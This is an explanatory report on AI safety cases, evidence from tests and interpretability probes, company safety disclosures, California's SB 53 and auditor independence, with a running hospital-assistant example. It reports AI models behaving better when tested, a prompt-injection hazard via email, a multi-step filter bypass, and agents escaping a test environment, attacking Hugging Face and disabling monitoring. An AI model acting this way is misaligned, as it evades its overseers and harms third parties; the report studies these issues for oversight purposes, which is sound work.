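Feakins and colleagues complained that AI researchers borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method, and they object specifically to how hazards are handled. A safety engineering team first lists what could go wrong. It then assesses each risk, decides how to control and monitor it, sets an acceptable level and formally records all of this. The safety case draws on that work, and without it a company has only the tests it happened to think of.

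One hazard for the hospital assistant might be that it reads an email containing an attacker's instructions and carries them out on the hospital's network. The 3,000 prohibited requests would never reveal this, because testers typed all of them directly into the chat app. A longer list wouldn't help, because someone has to ask how an attacker could reach the assistant. Britain's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but it did not identify the fire hazard that destroyed one of them in 2006.

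Engineers would also want evidence from much earlier in the model's life. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might change its training methods to limit what a model learns about biological weapons, or that managers might consider a design's risks before anyone builds it, for example if it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. They criticise work that makes a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect each other. They also object to one published template because it gives no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

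Researchers usually recommend safety cases for AI because other industries have used them for decades, but that record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the practices behind it.

A hazard list can't expose a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it. Still, evidence from development has an advantage over test results, because a model can't improve its training records by behaving well in a test. A record of what the developer rewarded during training helps to estimate $h$, whereas most testing depends on $s$. Without such a record, anyone interpreting even an excellent set of tests would have to start by guessing $h$.

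### Claims that tests can support

Defenders of behavioural testing can point out that most safety claims, including the register's original claim about cyberattack requests, aren't about hidden objectives. If the assistant's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the company would have about a 5% chance of seeing 3,000 clean trials. Such a result is therefore decent support for the claim, as long as the requests resemble real ones and the assistant doesn't treat tests differently. Tests are even better at showing that a model has an ability, since one working attack proves that the model can produce one.

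Seth and Sankarapu agree with most of this, but they disagree with the defenders' comparison to aviation and medical devices, where regulators also accept probabilities instead of proof. Engineers understand comparatively well how those products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. Frontier AI has no similar limits yet. An AI model, unlike an aircraft engine, may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

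### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity might settle the question if its behaviour can't. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on this activity to detect, for example, whether a reply is deceptive. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did materially better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the relevant data.

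These are impressive results, but they are harder to use when deception is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's replies is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of honest replies. In a million replies, it would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. That may be fine for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it is a poor basis for telling an insurer that the model has no hidden objective.

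Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that would combine probes with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity to see what it controls, and with comparisons of the model before and after safety training. An independent checker would repeat the work on a secure machine, apply thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the result even if it was a failure. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not yet feasible for models above 405 billion. Their sample claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons, which is much narrower than a claim that it has no hidden objective. They also admit that a probe could give the same answer every time without measuring what matters.

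Anthropic has invested heavily in this research but assesses it cautiously. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text work well enough that Anthropic uses them in its production monitors, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

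Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Seth and Sankarapu see that as a retreat from verification and treat Anthropic as the main exception, though Anthropic has looked less like one since December. The new priorities could give people who check safety claims useful tools sooner, but they also suggest that nobody expects to be able to certify a frontier model's aims by examining its internals any time soon.

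Some of the older evidence, such as models' written reasoning, is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read models' internal activity therefore have to improve just to make up for this loss.

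### Cutting the claim to fit

A developer can also make weaker claims, and Anthropic already uses graded terms for likelihood. Its August report describes unknown, severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". It supports this with four sub-claims, two of which conclude only "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The sub-claims draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and an alignment assessment.

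Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of Anthropic's four pieces of evidence would cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of three. Together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81 if they were independent, but the factor might be little more than three if all four depended on the model failing to recognise tests. The four probably fall in between, since the argument from training depends less on how the model behaves when someone is watching. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

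The invented company could also replace its claim that the assistant has no hidden objective with a promise to the insurer that the assistant can't send anything outside the hospital without a person's approval, whatever its objectives are. Researchers call this approach AI control. An auditor could check the promise by attacking the approval system, without needing to know the model's objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that control can limit risk, but object that it doesn't answer a question about the model itself.

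That may be good enough for the insurer, because it pays for damage and not for bad intentions. It would be less convenient for the hospitals, because somebody would have to approve every message. The hospitals would also depend on that person still reading the messages carefully after the first few hundred.

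## Whether companies' safety reports are complete, accurate and acted on

Suppose an auditor attacking the hospital assistant's approval system finds a way to send messages out without anyone's approval. The finding protects the hospitals only if somebody hears about it and fixes the system. The company might publish nothing, or publish a report that makes the weakness sound minor. It might also publish an accurate report and go on selling the assistant unchanged. So there are three separate questions to ask: whether the company published a report, whether the report was accurate, and whether it changed a decision. Outsiders can easily check the first online, and most of the research is about that question.

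### Public promises and public proof

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including on adversarial testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

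A zero on an indicator means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public proof. Just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything. The scores are therefore a better measure of disclosure than of compliance. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, because a company has a decent reason not to describe its defences to thieves. (The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The higher one can't be right, because five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, which caps the average at about 21%.)

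Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because their models produced neither. The two people scoring each indicator initially agreed on only 363 of 480 judgements, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. OpenAI scored highest overall but didn't get the point for reporting its model's limitations. Buyers evidently reward companies for describing what their models can do, but it is less clear whether they reward disclosure of weaknesses.

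According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the transparency of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, fell in 2025 after rising the year before. Developers disclose particularly little about AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers published a system card specific to the agent for only 4 of the 30 agents in one index. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from outside testing for 23.

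Legal deadlines seem to prompt companies to publish safety documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five companies published or updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked clear danger thresholds, outside audits or a named decision-maker.

### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

A published safety framework can commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

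Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Low marks against a nuclear plant's standards may partly reflect how young AI risk management is, but this gap suggests that most companies could improve by adopting practices already in use. The median company was furthest behind on governance, where few of the obstacles are technical. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

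Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. Suppose the invented company's framework says that it "may consider delaying release, as appropriate" if its assistant complies with more than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests. The assistant then complies with nine of 3,000, three times the limit. The company could briefly consider a delay, release the assistant anyway, and still have kept its promise.

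Companies have some reason to write this way, since they can't predict which safeguards will work on models they haven't built yet. But this means outsiders can't hold them to much. All 12 companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

Stelling and colleagues measured whether companies had written commitments down, which is weak evidence of whether they follow them. A company might run excellent tests that it left out of its framework, or describe an excellent process that its staff ignore. The researchers also based their criteria on an earlier paper led by one of them, Campos. Someone who doubts that AI companies should manage risk as airlines do would give different scores.

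### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January 1, 2026. Companies send their incident reports and internal-risk summaries to the state in confidence, so the public can't tell how many reports they have filed or how good the reports are.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has made at least two rounds of accusations against OpenAI based on the public documents. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

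The second accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law. It says the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model is supposed to get a tier from one to three for each risk. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It also says that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it published assessments of these models, remains the foundation of its approach.

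Anyone can check that the system cards omit the tiers, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. The company may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case a court would have to decide whether the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires should have included them. Loss of control is the hardest omission to explain. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess it, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July.

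The Midas Project could base this accusation on missing tiers only because OpenAI had written a specific framework.

The attack on Hugging Face didn't have to be reported under SB 53 because the state said it fell below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

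California responded to the attack by opening a formal investigation, and the Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. He sued on November 16, seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the state's unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far. The most serious enforcement action of the law's first year therefore seems to rest on older laws that the Attorney General could have used without SB 53.

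### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty

The lawsuit contains one of the few public comparisons between what a developer told the public and what it told investigators. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, or roughly a third, of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators.

A party to a lawsuit made these allegations, and the gap could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI may have found some incidents after it published its reports, or it may have used a narrower definition in public than investigators did. It probably had no legal duty to publish most of the incidents. Even so, the company could have described all 27 incidents accurately and still left readers with a badly wrong idea of how often it lost control.

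OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Both sides of the argument about candour can use this case. In October, OpenAI reported that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The Attorney General then cited the report in his complaint, which may discourage other developers from making similar disclosures. But investigators with legal powers apparently learned of about three times as many incidents as the company had volunteered.

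For most safety reports, nobody has made even this rough comparison. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them, about 350, as internal. For these, readers mainly have to rely on what the developer reports. The results may be right, but checking them requires logs that the developer holds.

Outsiders who see more than the public does are sometimes less reassured, as METR's reviewers were when they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public risk report. METR's own published work is also incomplete, though the problem is less serious. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that METR's spring study of four developers omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

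### Nineteen audits in New York City

New York City has an older disclosure law for AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify job candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Employers have to publish this ratio, which could embarrass them, so they have a reason to avoid the audit.

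The law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), citing Groves and colleagues, reports that employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. That is few for a city with so many employers, but nobody can calculate the compliance rate because the number of employers that should have published an audit is unknown. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided in good faith that its tool isn't covered, or may be breaking the law, and a job applicant who visits the website can't tell which.

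The published audits may not be comparable either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules specify what an audit should report and what data it should use, but let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two careful auditors could therefore examine the same tool and publish different results.

SB 53 avoids the worst of this because it covers only a few very large developers. They release their models with a lot of publicity, so a small nonprofit can check each system card for omissions. Outsiders can't do the same for models used only inside a company, because they don't know when a report about one is due. Legislators who extend reporting duties to the thousands of companies that build products on these models will have New York's problem unless they also require those companies to register,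 including the ones that believe they are exempt.

### From a finding to a fix

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests is still the clearest evidence that a safety test changed a decision. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper and three co-authors looked for similar effects from outside testing. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

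They then searched for what each company had done in response. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no qualifying response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

The share of serious warnings that companies ignored could be far below 86%, because a company can fix a problem without publicly responding to the finding. Suppose an outside tester tells the invented company that splitting an attack into twenty steps gets past its filter. The company retrains the filter within a week and mentions "improved safeguards" in its next release notes. The attack no longer works, but the finding still counts as having no response, because the company didn't say what it had fixed or who had found it. Companies may have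 good reasons for leaving out these details, such as not wanting to advertise a weakness in older versions that customers still use. Public evidence can't show how many of the findings without a response were actually ignored.

There may be errors in the other direction too. A company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work, and it would still count as a response. The sample also includes only published findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that some testing agreements could contain an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication. A developer would be most tempted to use such a clause when the findings were bad.

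The Belfer Center figure shows that outsiders usually can't tell what happened to a serious finding. A hospital deciding whether to keep using the assistant can't rely on a repair it has never heard of. There is also little record of governments acting. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings were taken up in policy to some extent, but only one case involved binding action.

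Companies could fix much of this with little effort. They could number every outside finding in the claims register and record whether they had fixed the problem, disputed it or decided to leave it unfixed, with the date of any retest. They could delay publishing the details until a fix was in place. Researchers could then count the fixes that now go unannounced, and a company that had made many of them would look better than it does now.

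### Comparing laws with promises

It is tempting to line up these results and ask whether law or voluntary reporting works better, but they come from very different tests.

| Evidence | Who | When | What researchers or officials looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 companies, including Adobe and Apple | Up to the end of 2024 | Public proof of keeping a promise |
| Safety frameworks | 12 AI developers | 2025 | Strength of the written promises |
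| SB 53 | A few very large developers | 2026 | Alleged breaches and official action |
| Local Law 144 | Employers using hiring tools | Second half of 2023 | Number of published audits |
| Outside evaluations | Frontier developers | March 2023 to August 2026 | Documented responses to findings |

Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments and, a year later, 34% on its framework. The drop doesn't show that it became less careful, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for adequate public evidence of each action, while Stelling and colleagues compared written policies with the practices of much older industries. The 19 audits in New York are also weak evidence of whether a frontier developer will obey SB 53, because a restaurant chain that screens applicants with software has different risks, lawyers and public attention.

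A better comparison would follow the same developers before and after a law took effect. For SB 53, researchers could compare system cards from 2025 and 2026, but they would have trouble separating the law's effect from the effects of the EU's code of practice, the summer's hacking incidents and the models' growing power. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little empirical evidence for choosing between voluntary and mandatory approaches, and one year of SB 53 has added little more.

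Illinois may provide a clearer test because its reporting duties start in 2027 and its annual audits in 2028. Researchers could check whether developers correct more errors in their reports once an auditor has to read the unredacted versions. Even that comparison will be harder to interpret if the six companies that signed the White House accord keep their promise to hire auditors by the end of this month.

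## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they audit

The six companies hiring auditors this month under the White House accord can largely decide what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't say who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, another could give full access to a firm it has no ties to, and both would comply. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

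### How a company can influence its auditor

Suppose the invented company pays an audit firm $400,000 a year, whatever the result, to check its claim about cyberattack requests. The auditor finds nine useful replies in 3,000 tests, where the company had reported none. If the auditor reports this, the company may hire another firm next year, and an auditor that had expected four more years of work would lose $1.6 million. The company can also narrow the scope of the audit, take weeks to hand over the logs, or insist on redacting the report. Under this pressure, the auditor may read the evidence leniently without noticing, even if the company never offers a bribe.

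Credit ratings show the effect of repeat business. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Auditors can depend on the companies they audit under all three regimes. Even under Illinois's rules on financial interests and fees, a developer could replace an auditor after a harsh report. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer usually sets the terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves timing and depth to the developer's judgment. In the market,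 a company that wants a certificate to show its customers can choose the certifier. An insurer that pays for its own audit has more reason than that company to want accurate findings.

*A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, says that many assessors are small enough to be financially vulnerable to the companies they assess. Even a well-funded charity depends on developers for access to their next models. A comment under the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* says that Redwood Research mostly avoids this problem, because losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" rather than a threat to its existence. Losing such relationships would do more harm to an organisation that mainly reviews developers' confidential evidence.

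### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, it has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor, which the plant hires and pays. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

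In 2009 the researchers and the state's pollution regulator began a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
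- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same kind of engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit (at 75% to 100% of it), while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

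The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining it.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

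Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but they hadn't randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat checks help less if plants can still hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation, and random assignment helps less if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

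### Repeating a measurement that nobody is sure of

An engineer who repeats a chimney measurement ten days later with the same instrument can expect a similar result, but two honest AI auditors may get very different results because one is better at attacking models. Suppose the first auditor gets past the hospital assistant's filter with a twenty-step attack, and the second tries for a week and fails. If the first auditor's bonus depended on agreeing with the second, the first would lose it for finding an attack that the second missed.

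A second team can still repeat the parts of an AI audit that have a right answer, such as the regrading and version checks in the register example. The other parts could be tested using a theoretical idea that Duflo and colleagues mention, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This may suit AI better than factories. A government institute could train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and include that copy among the models it sends to auditors. An auditor that missed the flaw might be incompetent rather than lenient, but a hospital would want to avoid that auditor either way.

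The model may also react to the auditor. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user seemed to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are a good reason for anyone repeating a check to look like an ordinary customer.

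Another difficulty is the small number of qualified auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw from in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Drawing lots among two or three qualified auditors would still take the choice away from the developer, but an auditor could reasonably expect to be assigned the same client again soon.

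### What inspectors find in financial audits

Financial auditors show how confident they are by giving either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather more evidence and state that, in their opinion, the accounts are fair. For the hospital assistant, limited assurance would mean "we found no sign that the failure rate exceeds 1 in 1,000", and reasonable assurance would mean "in our opinion, it doesn't". Even reasonable assurance doesn't guarantee that there is no fraud, although many people believe it does.

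After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board is a private nonprofit that sets rules for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

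The board's inspectors review selected audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence. The board's staff reported at least one serious deficiency in about 40% of the audits inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Such a deficiency means the auditor signed without enough evidence for some part of its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors fell short despite having detailed standards, long experience and the prospect of inspection. Nobody inspects AI audits in this way, so the lack of a similar list of failures for them is only weak evidence that AI audits are sound.

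### Four levels of assurance for AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues adapted the idea of graded confidence into four AI Assurance Levels. The levels depend on how much time the auditor has, how much it can see and whether it has to trust the company.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can catch | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
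| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Sloppy work, selective reporting of good results, broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All model weights and training data, any relevant employee or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |
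| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At Level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call the result an audit. The payment rules are stricter at Level 3, where someone other than the audited company must pay. Level 4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties and is meant to convince a reader who expects the company to cheat.

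Brundage and colleagues thought in January that Level 1 was already achievable and that Level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and agreed on methods. They considered Levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now, but guessed that with large investments they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively. They recommend Level 1 for all frontier AI and Level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, and Brundage founded a nonprofit to promote frontier AI auditing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, deserve some caution because of these ties.

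They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first Level 1 audits. METR (2025) read the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. METR's spring 2026 study of four developers included the models' raw written reasoning, but METR reports an assessment window of only one month. The study therefore had some of the breadth of Level 2 and the timetable of Level 1. The METR team now working inside Anthropic has much of the access that Level 2 requires, but it started only in October. No developer appears to have published a complete Level 2 audit, and Level 3 still looks a long way off.

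### The dispute over METR

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. In September 2026, critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes.

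METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing their models.

METR's answer on funding is good because it removes the most direct way for a client to punish an auditor. Its answer on timing is weaker. American rules would normally bar a financial auditor from working on the audit of a company whose board included their spouse. Even an appointment made soon after an investigation can make outsiders wonder what people expected beforehand, though it isn't evidence that anyone softened a finding. The complaint about effective altruism is about the opposite bias, since someone who fears an AI catastrophe may be too quick to see signs of one. An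 investigator could have both biases, and they wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

Outsiders can partly judge METR's independence by how it publishes. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed, so readers could check whether any criticism had been dropped. METR also read the unredacted text and, in the later review, assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

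Auditors who work inside a company can also lose their independence by befriending its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join the staff for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. As a compromise, METR could replace some of the embedded team every few months, though it would need enough qualified people.

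### Who should choose and pay

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is a clearinghouse between developers and auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal one that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and help fund them with industry fees. Level 2 audits of six leading developers might cost $6 million a year or somewhat more, a small sum for companies of that size. A developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work, though it could still be slow to hand over the logs.

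But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless a law or its customers pressed it to take part. The proposal also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. An administration that could influence the assignments might send a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to its rival, so the clearinghouse would need to publish its method for assigning auditors.

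Accreditation deals mainly with competence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Interface, a European think tank, wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and actively oversee them. This would help a hospital that can't tell a good auditor from a bad one. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and they still reported illegal plants as legal because their clients wanted them to.

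Rules on auditors' finances and employment can remove some obvious conflicts of interest. A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could serve as specialists on an audit but not lead it, and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company. Allowing recent employees to serve as specialists seems sensible in such a small field, because a blanket two-year ban would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

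A cap on how much an auditor earns from one client is harder to apply. In finance, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist with five equal clients would earn 20% from each and exceed the limit with all of them. The cap also would not have prevented the audit failure at Enron, which disclosed that it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million for 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The partners who handled Enron had far more to lose than the firm as a whole, so a rule for AI auditors should also cover what each lead auditor stands to gain.

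None of these measures gives an auditor access to evidence that the company wants to withhold. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion or refuse to give one when a client withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw a similar adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. If the invented company won't release its logs, the auditor should report publicly that it couldn't support the claim and give the refusal as the reason.

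Brundage and colleagues also propose a public "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. For frontier AI, this looks like the most useful addition to pooled fees, because an inspector can redo part of an audit even when there are only three auditors. Random assignment makes more sense for hospital chatbots and hiring tools, where there could eventually be thousands of clients and dozens of audit firms.

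### A standards body run by the industry

The leading developers may set up their own body before any government does. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht summarises. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which proposed an American-led organisation similar to FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms.

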